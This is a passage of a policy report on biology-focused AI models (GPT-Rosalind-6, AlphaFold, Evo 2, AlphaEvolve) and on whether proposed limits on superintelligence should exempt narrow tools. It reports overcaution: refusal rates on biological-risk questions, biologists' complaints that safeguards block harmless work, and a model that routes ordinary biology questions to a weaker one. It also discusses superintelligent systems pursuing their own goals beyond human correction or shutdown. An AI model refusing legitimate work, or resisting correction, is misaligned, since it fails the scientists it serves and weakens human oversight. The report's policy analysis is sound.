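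The newest model, GPT-Rosalind-6, came out on 30 October 2026 for a limited set of organisations at the Research level. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that applicants must show a legitimate mission in the life sciences, a credible use for the model, and proper control over who uses it. Government bodies have a separate route for approved work on biosecurity, health preparedness and biodefence. Customers must also have a qualified person review the model's results before using them in an experiment, a publication or an important decision.

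OpenAI's conditions resemble the stricter levels of NTI's framework, but they apply to a general-purpose model. GPT-Rosalind-6 has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's main model. The two differ in which questions they answer and who may use them. On a set of questions about biological risks, GPT-6 Astra refused 29.2% and GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4%. With refusals counted as wrong, GPT-6 Astra answered 63.3% correctly and GPT-Rosalind-6 answered 78.3% correctly.

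OpenAI says that GPT-Rosalind-6 still refuses requests to make biological weapons. But since the weights are the same, OpenAI depends on vetting and refusals to keep the extra answers from the public. It can tighten both at any time, because the model stays on its servers.

Vetting restricts who can use the agent, but not who can use the biological AI tools it runs. When OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind, it also released a free plugin that connects its models to more than 50 scientific databases and tools, including ones for looking up protein structures. Anyone can use the plugin with OpenAI's ordinary models. Open access is reasonable for harmless tools, which scientists shouldn't have to apply to use. It also means the ordinary models' refusals matter as much as the vetting.

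### Complaints from biologists

Scientists Teran interviewed suggested that safeguards on general-purpose models often block harmless work. Some experts had also noticed a pause in efforts to connect language models to outside biological tools. Teran thinks the pause may reflect caution at Anthropic and OpenAI.

The Irish Times reports that Anthropic's Fable model, for example, passes most requests about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8, an older model that Anthropic considers safer for those subjects. A student asking about photosynthesis might therefore get a weaker model because the same rule has to cover questions about pathogens.

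None of these sources measures how much legitimate work the safeguards prevent. Astra's refusal rate of 29.2% doesn't measure this, because the test consists of questions about biological risk. ABLE's refusals are also ambiguous. Most people would want a model to refuse to help a stranger with that project, but a vaccine team might need to do something similar. To measure the problem, companies could have biologists submit ordinary research requests and then publish how many the model refuses.

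Trusted access helps scientists whose employers can apply. OpenAI has a plan for academic laboratories, but only at American universities. Laboratories elsewhere need an Enterprise or Business agreement. An independent biologist, or a small institute in a poor country, may be left with the model that refuses the most requests. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested relying on the procedures that drug companies already use for dangerous materials. That would speed up vetting for those companies but would not help scientists outside them.

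### Who is responsible for the combination?

Suppose an AI agent runs an open design tool on a rented computer and sends the result to a laboratory. Under the EU's rules, the maker of the agent's general-purpose model may have to assess biological risks, but the maker of the design tool probably does not. The Frontier Model Forum rightly concludes that "no single entity" can manage these risks, but if nobody has a specific duty, each party can expect another to catch the problem.

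A sensible way to divide responsibility is by what each party can see and stop.

| Party | What it can usually see | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's maker, if the agent runs on its servers | The request and the steps the agent takes | Vet the user, refuse the request or stop the project |
| The maker of the biological AI tool | Requests to an API, but nothing after a download | Test the tool with agents before release and choose how to release it |
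| The host of the computers | The customer's account and how much computing it uses, but seldom the purpose | Check the customer and suspend the account |
| The laboratory or DNA supplier | The order and the customer | Refuse to make the material |

The agent's maker should carry the most responsibility while it hosts the agent, because it sees more of the project than anyone else. If a user supplies an obscure design tool, the maker can fairly object that it didn't write the tool and can't test every program a user might install. That objection is weak for tools the maker connected to the agent itself, or for well-known ones that an agent can easily find.

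Developers of biological AI tools can no longer assume that a program that is hard to use will keep beginners out. Before releasing a risky tool, they should test whether a current AI agent can install and run it. The test would take little effort, and developers could test a design tool on a harmless protein. Developers of ordinary structure predictors would have little reason to run this test, since making those tools easier to use is mostly a benefit.

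A cloud laboratory's duties matter most when no company is monitoring the agent. People can remove the safeguards from openly released general-purpose models. Someone who runs such a model and an open design tool on their own computer needs nobody's permission until they order DNA or laboratory work. The laboratory should therefore check its customers and the purpose of their experiments, even when an agent places the order.

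Contracts can fill some of the gaps. OpenAI's requirement for human review makes its customers responsible for checking results before acting on them, which also protects against ordinary scientific mistakes. But a contract binds only those who sign it, and the people most likely to cause harm are unlikely to apply for access.

### Will narrow tools remain a separate category?

Specialised tools still have an advantage on many tasks. Teran cites a November 2025 study in *Nature Communications* in which specialised DNA models were better than broad ones at predicting how active a gene would be and at finding mutations that change its activity. Fine-tuning the broad models might close the gap. The broad models were also limited to DNA, so the study doesn't directly compare a specialised tool with a chatbot.

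ABLE offers more direct evidence that general-purpose and narrow systems still complement each other. Even the best general-purpose models worked by running a design tool and reading AlphaFold 3's predictions, and an agent that can run an accurate program in minutes has little need to learn to do the program's task itself.

Some biological AI tools are merging. RFdiffusion3, which the University of Washington released in December 2025, combines abilities that used to require several design models and is about ten times faster than its predecessor. It is still a narrow system by this report's definition, but an agent using it has fewer programs to choose and connect.

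General-purpose models are also getting better at specialised work. In a test with the gene therapy company Dyno Therapeutics, the first GPT-Rosalind predicted the function of unpublished RNA sequences. The best of its ten attempts ranked above the 95th percentile of 57 earlier scores by human experts. OpenAI did not report how the best specialised model would have done on the same test.

A newer general-purpose model can also outperform an older one adapted for biology. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) says that the company made that version by training its general-purpose GPT-5.5 further. GPT-Rosalind-6 had no extra training, yet it scored 49.6% on OpenAI's medicinal chemistry test, compared with 28.9% for version 5.5, and 37.7% on a genomics test, compared with 16.7%. These are the company's own results, and the newer model started from a stronger base, so they don't show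 that specialised training is useless.

Structure prediction will probably remain the job of a specialised tool for longer than reading papers or analysing data, because AlphaFold already does it well and with little compute. But biologists may start getting their predictions through a general-purpose product much sooner. If a general-purpose model learns to predict structures itself, the rules for general-purpose models will cover that ability. If it runs AlphaFold in the background, those rules will cover the model but not AlphaFold, though the biologist may not notice the difference.

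## Should limits on advanced AI exempt systems like AlphaFold?

Some people who want governments to slow or stop work on the most general AI also want systems like AlphaFold to continue. They worry about superintelligence, AI much better than people at nearly all intellectual work. If such a system pursued its own goals, people might be unable to correct it or switch it off. AlphaFold has no goals, and millions of people have used it. Supporters of this exemption therefore argue that governments could ban superintelligence and still get most of the scientific benefit of AI from narrower tools.

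*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) points out that some of the most capable AI systems, including those that make scientific predictions, are fairly narrow. Anthony Aguirre is a physicist who helps run the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks. He thinks nuclear physics doesn't need an artificial physicist, because it already has human ones who would do better work with better tools. He accepts that delaying superintelligence would also delay some cures, and calls this "a real cost". But he argues that people could still build it once they knew how to do so safely, whereas they could not undo a disaster.

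AlphaFold is good evidence that a narrow system can transform part of a science, but weaker evidence that narrow systems could do the same in every field. It had a large public archive to learn from and a clear measure of success. Many scientific problems have neither. For example, no archive lists the right drug target for each disease.

### What each proposal would allow

Eric Drexler, then at Oxford University, proposed an early version of the idea in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He observed that studies of superintelligence usually imagined a single mind pursuing goals, and suggested thinking instead about a growing collection of AI services that perform tasks for people. Lee (2021), in *Implications of the Comprehensive AI Services Framework on AI Safety Research*, explains that each service would deliver bounded results, using bounded resources in a bounded time. A service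 could still be superhuman at its own task.

AlphaFold fits this description well, but Drexler did not propose a legal exemption. In his workshop slides, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (Drexler, 2019), he called his model "mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive". He did not rule out agents either, and treated them as one "class of service-providing products" (quoted in the EA Forum's *Comprehensive AI Services*). The services he described would also automate AI research, which other proposals would restrict.

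The *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), a one-sentence public appeal, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. A short accompanying explanation contrasts AI tools, which may improve health and prosperity, with systems that could "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". AlphaFold needs no exemption from such a ban because it falls far outside that definition. But the appeal sets no limit on how close to superintelligence a developer may come, so it gives little guidance on models that are broader than AlphaFold.

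Aguirre offers a more detailed test. He looks at a system's autonomy, generality and intelligence, and considers the combination of all three the most dangerous. A system counts as strong in intelligence if it matches human experts at its best tasks. Aguirre lists AlphaFold as strong in intelligence but not in generality. His rules become stricter as a system becomes strong in more of the three:

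- **None:** no special requirements.
- **One:** no conditions on training, but possibly a safety case before release, depending on the risk. A safety case is a documented argument that a system is safe enough for its intended use.
- **Two:** registration before training, then a safety case and independent audits before release.
- **All three:** government approval before training, and guaranteed limits on the risk of major harm before release.

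Aguirre would also ban any model that takes more than 10^27 operations to train or performs more than 10^20 operations a second when it runs, until governments agreed to lift the cap. Developers of systems strong in all three would have to pay for any harm the systems caused, even if nobody could prove negligence. A developer could avoid this strict liability by showing that a system was narrow, with a "fixed and quite limited scope" of tasks. Aguirre's category of "Tool AI" is much broader than narrow AI, because it also includes general systems that cannot act independently and general systems that are no better than people.

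*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) relies much more on compute. The paper, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, proposes a treaty led by the United States and China. Training runs below 10^22 operations would need no approval. Those between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and larger ones would be illegal. The limit for further training of a model that existed before the treaty would be lower, at 10^23.

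The treaty would encourage research on specific applications such as drug discovery, materials science and climate modelling, provided it did not advance general cognitive abilities. Its technical body could also exempt activities it considered safe, such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, from the training limits.

Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, partly by slowing research. Like the 2025 statement, this proposal targets superintelligence, and AlphaFold is well outside that target. But slowing research also requires deciding which research counts, and the answer is much less obvious for a system that helps to improve other AI systems.

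### Four systems under the tests

AlphaFold 3 is the simplest case. Evo 2, a genome model, is broader but still limited to biology. GPT-Rosalind-6, OpenAI's model for biologists, has the same weights as the company's main general-purpose model.

The fourth case, AlphaEvolve, searches for better algorithms. Google DeepMind announced it in 2025. A person supplies a problem and a program that scores possible solutions. Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, then proposes changes to the code. AlphaEvolve scores the new versions automatically and uses the best ones as starting points for the next round.

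Aguirre classified AlphaFold himself. The other entries in his row apply his definitions to systems he did not discuss.

| | AlphaFold 3 | Evo 2 | AlphaEvolve | GPT-Rosalind-6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler: is the task bounded? | Yes | Yes | Yes, in each run | Depends on the use |
| *Statement on Superintelligence*: is it superintelligence? | No | No | No | No |
| Aguirre: strong in how many of the three? | One | One or two | Two or three | Two or three |
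| Scher and colleagues: could a developer train a new one? | Yes, with approval | Only with a special exception | Needs no new training if it uses an existing model | Not from scratch |

The treaty and Aguirre's plan would both allow AlphaFold 3, but on different conditions. Under the treaty, training it would require approval because it took almost 14 times the threshold amount of compute. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be at the training site and agree in writing, and the developer could use only AI techniques on an approved list. Aguirre's plan would not require permission to train AlphaFold 3.

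Aguirre understates how much compute such systems can need when he says that AlphaFold used 1/100,000 as much as GPT-4. AlphaFold 3 used about 1/145 of the roughly 2 × 10^25 operations he estimates for GPT-4. The discrepancy makes no difference under his cap, which is about 7,000 times AlphaFold 3's total, but it matters a good deal under a limit as low as the one Scher and colleagues propose.

The treaty would make a new model the size of Evo 2's largest version illegal unless the technical body made an exception. That version has about 40 billion weights and was trained on about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, which took about 2.2 × 10^24 operations by the usual rule of thumb for training compute. Aguirre's test is harder to apply. Evo 2 can do many tasks that nobody specifically trained it for, which is part of his definition of generality, but all of them involve DNA.

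AlphaEvolve shows why a system's use can matter as much as its design. Running it on an existing version of Gemini is not training, so the treaty's training limits wouldn't apply. A scientist could use AlphaEvolve to improve a method for analysing proteins, but Google DeepMind has also used it to shorten Gemini's training slightly and to simplify a circuit in an AI chip. The treaty would restrict research into more efficient AI chips, so it would permit the protein work but restrict the chip work. Drexler's framework has no such boundary, because it treats AI development as another set of tasks for AI services.

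An exemption for GPT-Rosalind-6 would depend on whether the model is judged by its abilities or its purpose. Its abilities are those of a general-purpose model, and Aguirre would count it as strong in all three properties if it could carry out long projects without much supervision. It might still pass as medical technology if only its purpose counted. An exemption based on purpose alone could therefore let a company continue developing its most general model by offering a version to biologists.

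The treaty does allow a more modest specialised chatbot. A developer could give an existing general-purpose model further training in biology, without approval if that training took fewer than 10^22 operations and with approval if it took up to 10^23.

These cases suggest that an exemption should depend on the data a model was trained on and what it can produce. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit abilities directly, but chose to limit compute because nobody can confidently predict what a new general model will be able to do. This is much less of a problem for a narrow model. With more compute, AlphaFold 3 might become more accurate, but it would not learn to write software. Regulators could reasonably let such a model exceed a compute limit meant for general models.

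### Would tools remain tools?

The writer Gwern Branwen argued in a 2016 essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, that this division would not last, partly for economic reasons. A tool has to wait for a person to read its answer and decide what to do, while an agent can act at once. A company that takes the person out of the process can work faster and more cheaply, which puts pressure on its competitors to do the same.

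Branwen also thought that agents would be better at the intellectual work itself. An agent can decide which data to collect, which experiment to run next and how long to spend on a hard problem. A system that makes those choices well should learn more than one that only receives the data people give it. If so, the best predictor might have to be an agent, and a ban on agents would then sacrifice predictive ability as well as convenience.

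AlphaFold's history supports only part of this argument. The 2024 version still takes a list of molecules and predicts their shape, and its makers improved it greatly without giving it any freedom to act. But general-purpose agents now run AlphaFold as a tool and choose what to do with its predictions, as one would expect from Branwen's economic argument.

Exempting AlphaFold therefore doesn't require exempting every product that contains it. Aguirre's way of counting compute would help because it adds up all the computation behind an answer, including the training of every model involved. An agent could not qualify as a small system just because it used AlphaFold for the last step.

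Aguirre's liability rules address the economic pressure to make systems autonomous. If a company had to pay for any harm done by a highly capable, general and autonomous system, it might decide that keeping a person in charge was cheaper. The rules would work best where courts could identify the company and make it pay. They would have less effect on a developer abroad, and they don't address Branwen's claim that agents learn better. Aguirre concedes that improving one of his three properties tends to increase the others, and that a very general and capable system may be hard to keep from becoming autonomous.

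### Danger without autonomy

A narrow system can be dangerous without any autonomy, as the 2022 experiment with drug-discovery software suggested. Aguirre says in a note that an expert virology system should probably face stricter rules "even if narrow and passive". This is sensible, but it means that his three properties can't settle every case, and a regulator would also have to look at the system's subject. The treaty gives medical technology as an example of what might deserve an exception, while Aguirre gives virology as a reason for more scrutiny. Both can be right about particular systems, so "biology" is too broad a category for an exemption.

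The treaty's compute limits would do little about small biological AI tools. RFdiffusion, which designs proteins, was trained with about 1/47 of the compute at which monitoring begins. A tool of the same size trained on dangerous viruses would also need no approval, while training a new model like Evo 2 would be illegal, even though Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect people out of its training data. The treaty was designed to prevent superintelligence, so this gap doesn't defeat its purpose, but governments should not treat an exemption from it as a finding that a biological tool is safe to publish.

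The simplest solution is to separate limits meant to stop superintelligence from whatever checks apply to biological tools. AlphaFold could be exempt from the limits and still be subject to the checks, which would probably be light in its case.

### Discoveries that need general models

Another objection is that the most useful scientific systems may no longer be narrow. For example, Google DeepMind has built both a narrow and a more general system to look for faster ways of multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. In 2022 it presented AlphaTensor, which specialised in this problem. AlphaEvolve, the more general system, later found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The best method Google DeepMind knew of for that case, from 1969, needed 49. AlphaTensor had improved on the old method for four-by-four matrices only in a more restricted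 kind of arithmetic.

This is only one problem, and saving a single multiplication doesn't show that a general model can produce a new medicine. Still, the model's knowledge of programming helped it beat a specialist system from the same company. Agents can also combine tasks that structure predictors don't attempt. A scientist might reasonably doubt that narrow tools alone could provide nearly as much benefit.

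Defenders of limits can answer that scientists could keep using the general models they already have. The treaty would let companies continue running these models, so AlphaEvolve could still use one. Aguirre's cap would also allow new general models up to 10^27 operations, subject to his other rules. He cites the economist Michael Webb, a former DeepMind researcher, who thought that the models available around the time of GPT-4 were enough for 20 or 30 years of "incredible economic growth". This was a guess, and it was about the economy rather than science, but scientists plausibly have not yet found all the uses of existing models.

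One compromise is to give a model some general knowledge and then specialise it heavily. Aguirre suggests using half of a limited compute budget for general training and half for a narrower range of tasks. Some narrow jobs seem to need broad knowledge. His example is driving, where a car must safely handle situations its designers never listed. Biology probably has such jobs too, and a system built this way might do them well while remaining close to human level at everything else.

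Even so, a strict limit would give up some discoveries, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty "forgoes beneficial AI capabilities". Whether that is worth it depends mainly on how likely a catastrophe is without the limit, which can't be judged from AlphaFold's success. People who think the danger is remote have little reason to accept the delay, but those who put the chance of human extinction at 10%, which Scher and colleagues say is close to many experts' estimates, could accept a long delay.

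### Who would check the exemption?

Inspectors can check that a model is narrow more easily than they can check that a general model is safe. If a company says it is training a protein model, inspectors can look at the code and data. A model trained only on molecular structures and sequences will not work as a chatbot. The treaty would give inspectors this access for every training run above 10^22 operations and let them examine copies of the model during training.

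Smaller projects would be much harder to find. The treaty would allow people to keep clusters outside monitored facilities if they had no more computing power than 16 H100s, a common AI chip. Scher and colleagues calculate that such a cluster could perform 10^22 operations in 7.3 days. It could train a model like RFdiffusion in about four hours, or one the size of AlphaFold 3 in about 100 days. Training the larger model without approval would break the treaty, but nobody would be monitoring the chips. The same cluster would need about two years to perform 10^24 operations, so the treaty would be better at detecting large general models than small dangerous ones.

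Checking research is harder than checking a finished model. The treaty permits work on drug discovery only if it doesn't advance general cognitive abilities, but scientists often can't know in advance where a method will be useful. AlphaFold 3 uses a technique that had become popular for generating images, and a method invented for proteins could likewise spread to chatbots. Scher and colleagues propose interviewing researchers and placing auditors in organisations, possibly including ambitious protein laboratories, whose work is difficult to distinguish from prohibited research.

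Officials might also have to lower the compute limits. Scher and colleagues cite evidence that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability in language models has fallen by about two-thirds each year. If that continued despite the research restrictions, and officials lowered the 10^24 limit to match, within two years the limit would fall to the amount of compute used to train AlphaFold 3. An exemption for narrow models written into the treaty would protect scientists better than the present gap between AlphaFold 3 and the limit.

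Inspection would raise particular problems for Isomorphic Labs, which won't disclose how it built IsoDDE. If training a successor took more than 10^22 operations, as AlphaFold 3 did, the company would have to show its code and data to the treaty's technical staff. The data might include structures that drug companies regard as trade secrets. The treaty would forbid inspectors to remove data and require a record of who saw it, but a company might still worry about showing its methods to representatives of two foreign governments.

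Either of those governments could also block a training run or veto an exception. Britain would have no vote at first, even though Isomorphic and Google DeepMind are based in London. A dispute between Washington and Beijing could therefore delay even a narrow British model for designing medicines. Fixed deadlines and a right of appeal would reduce that risk, and so would letting national authorities approve models trained only on an agreed list of scientific data.
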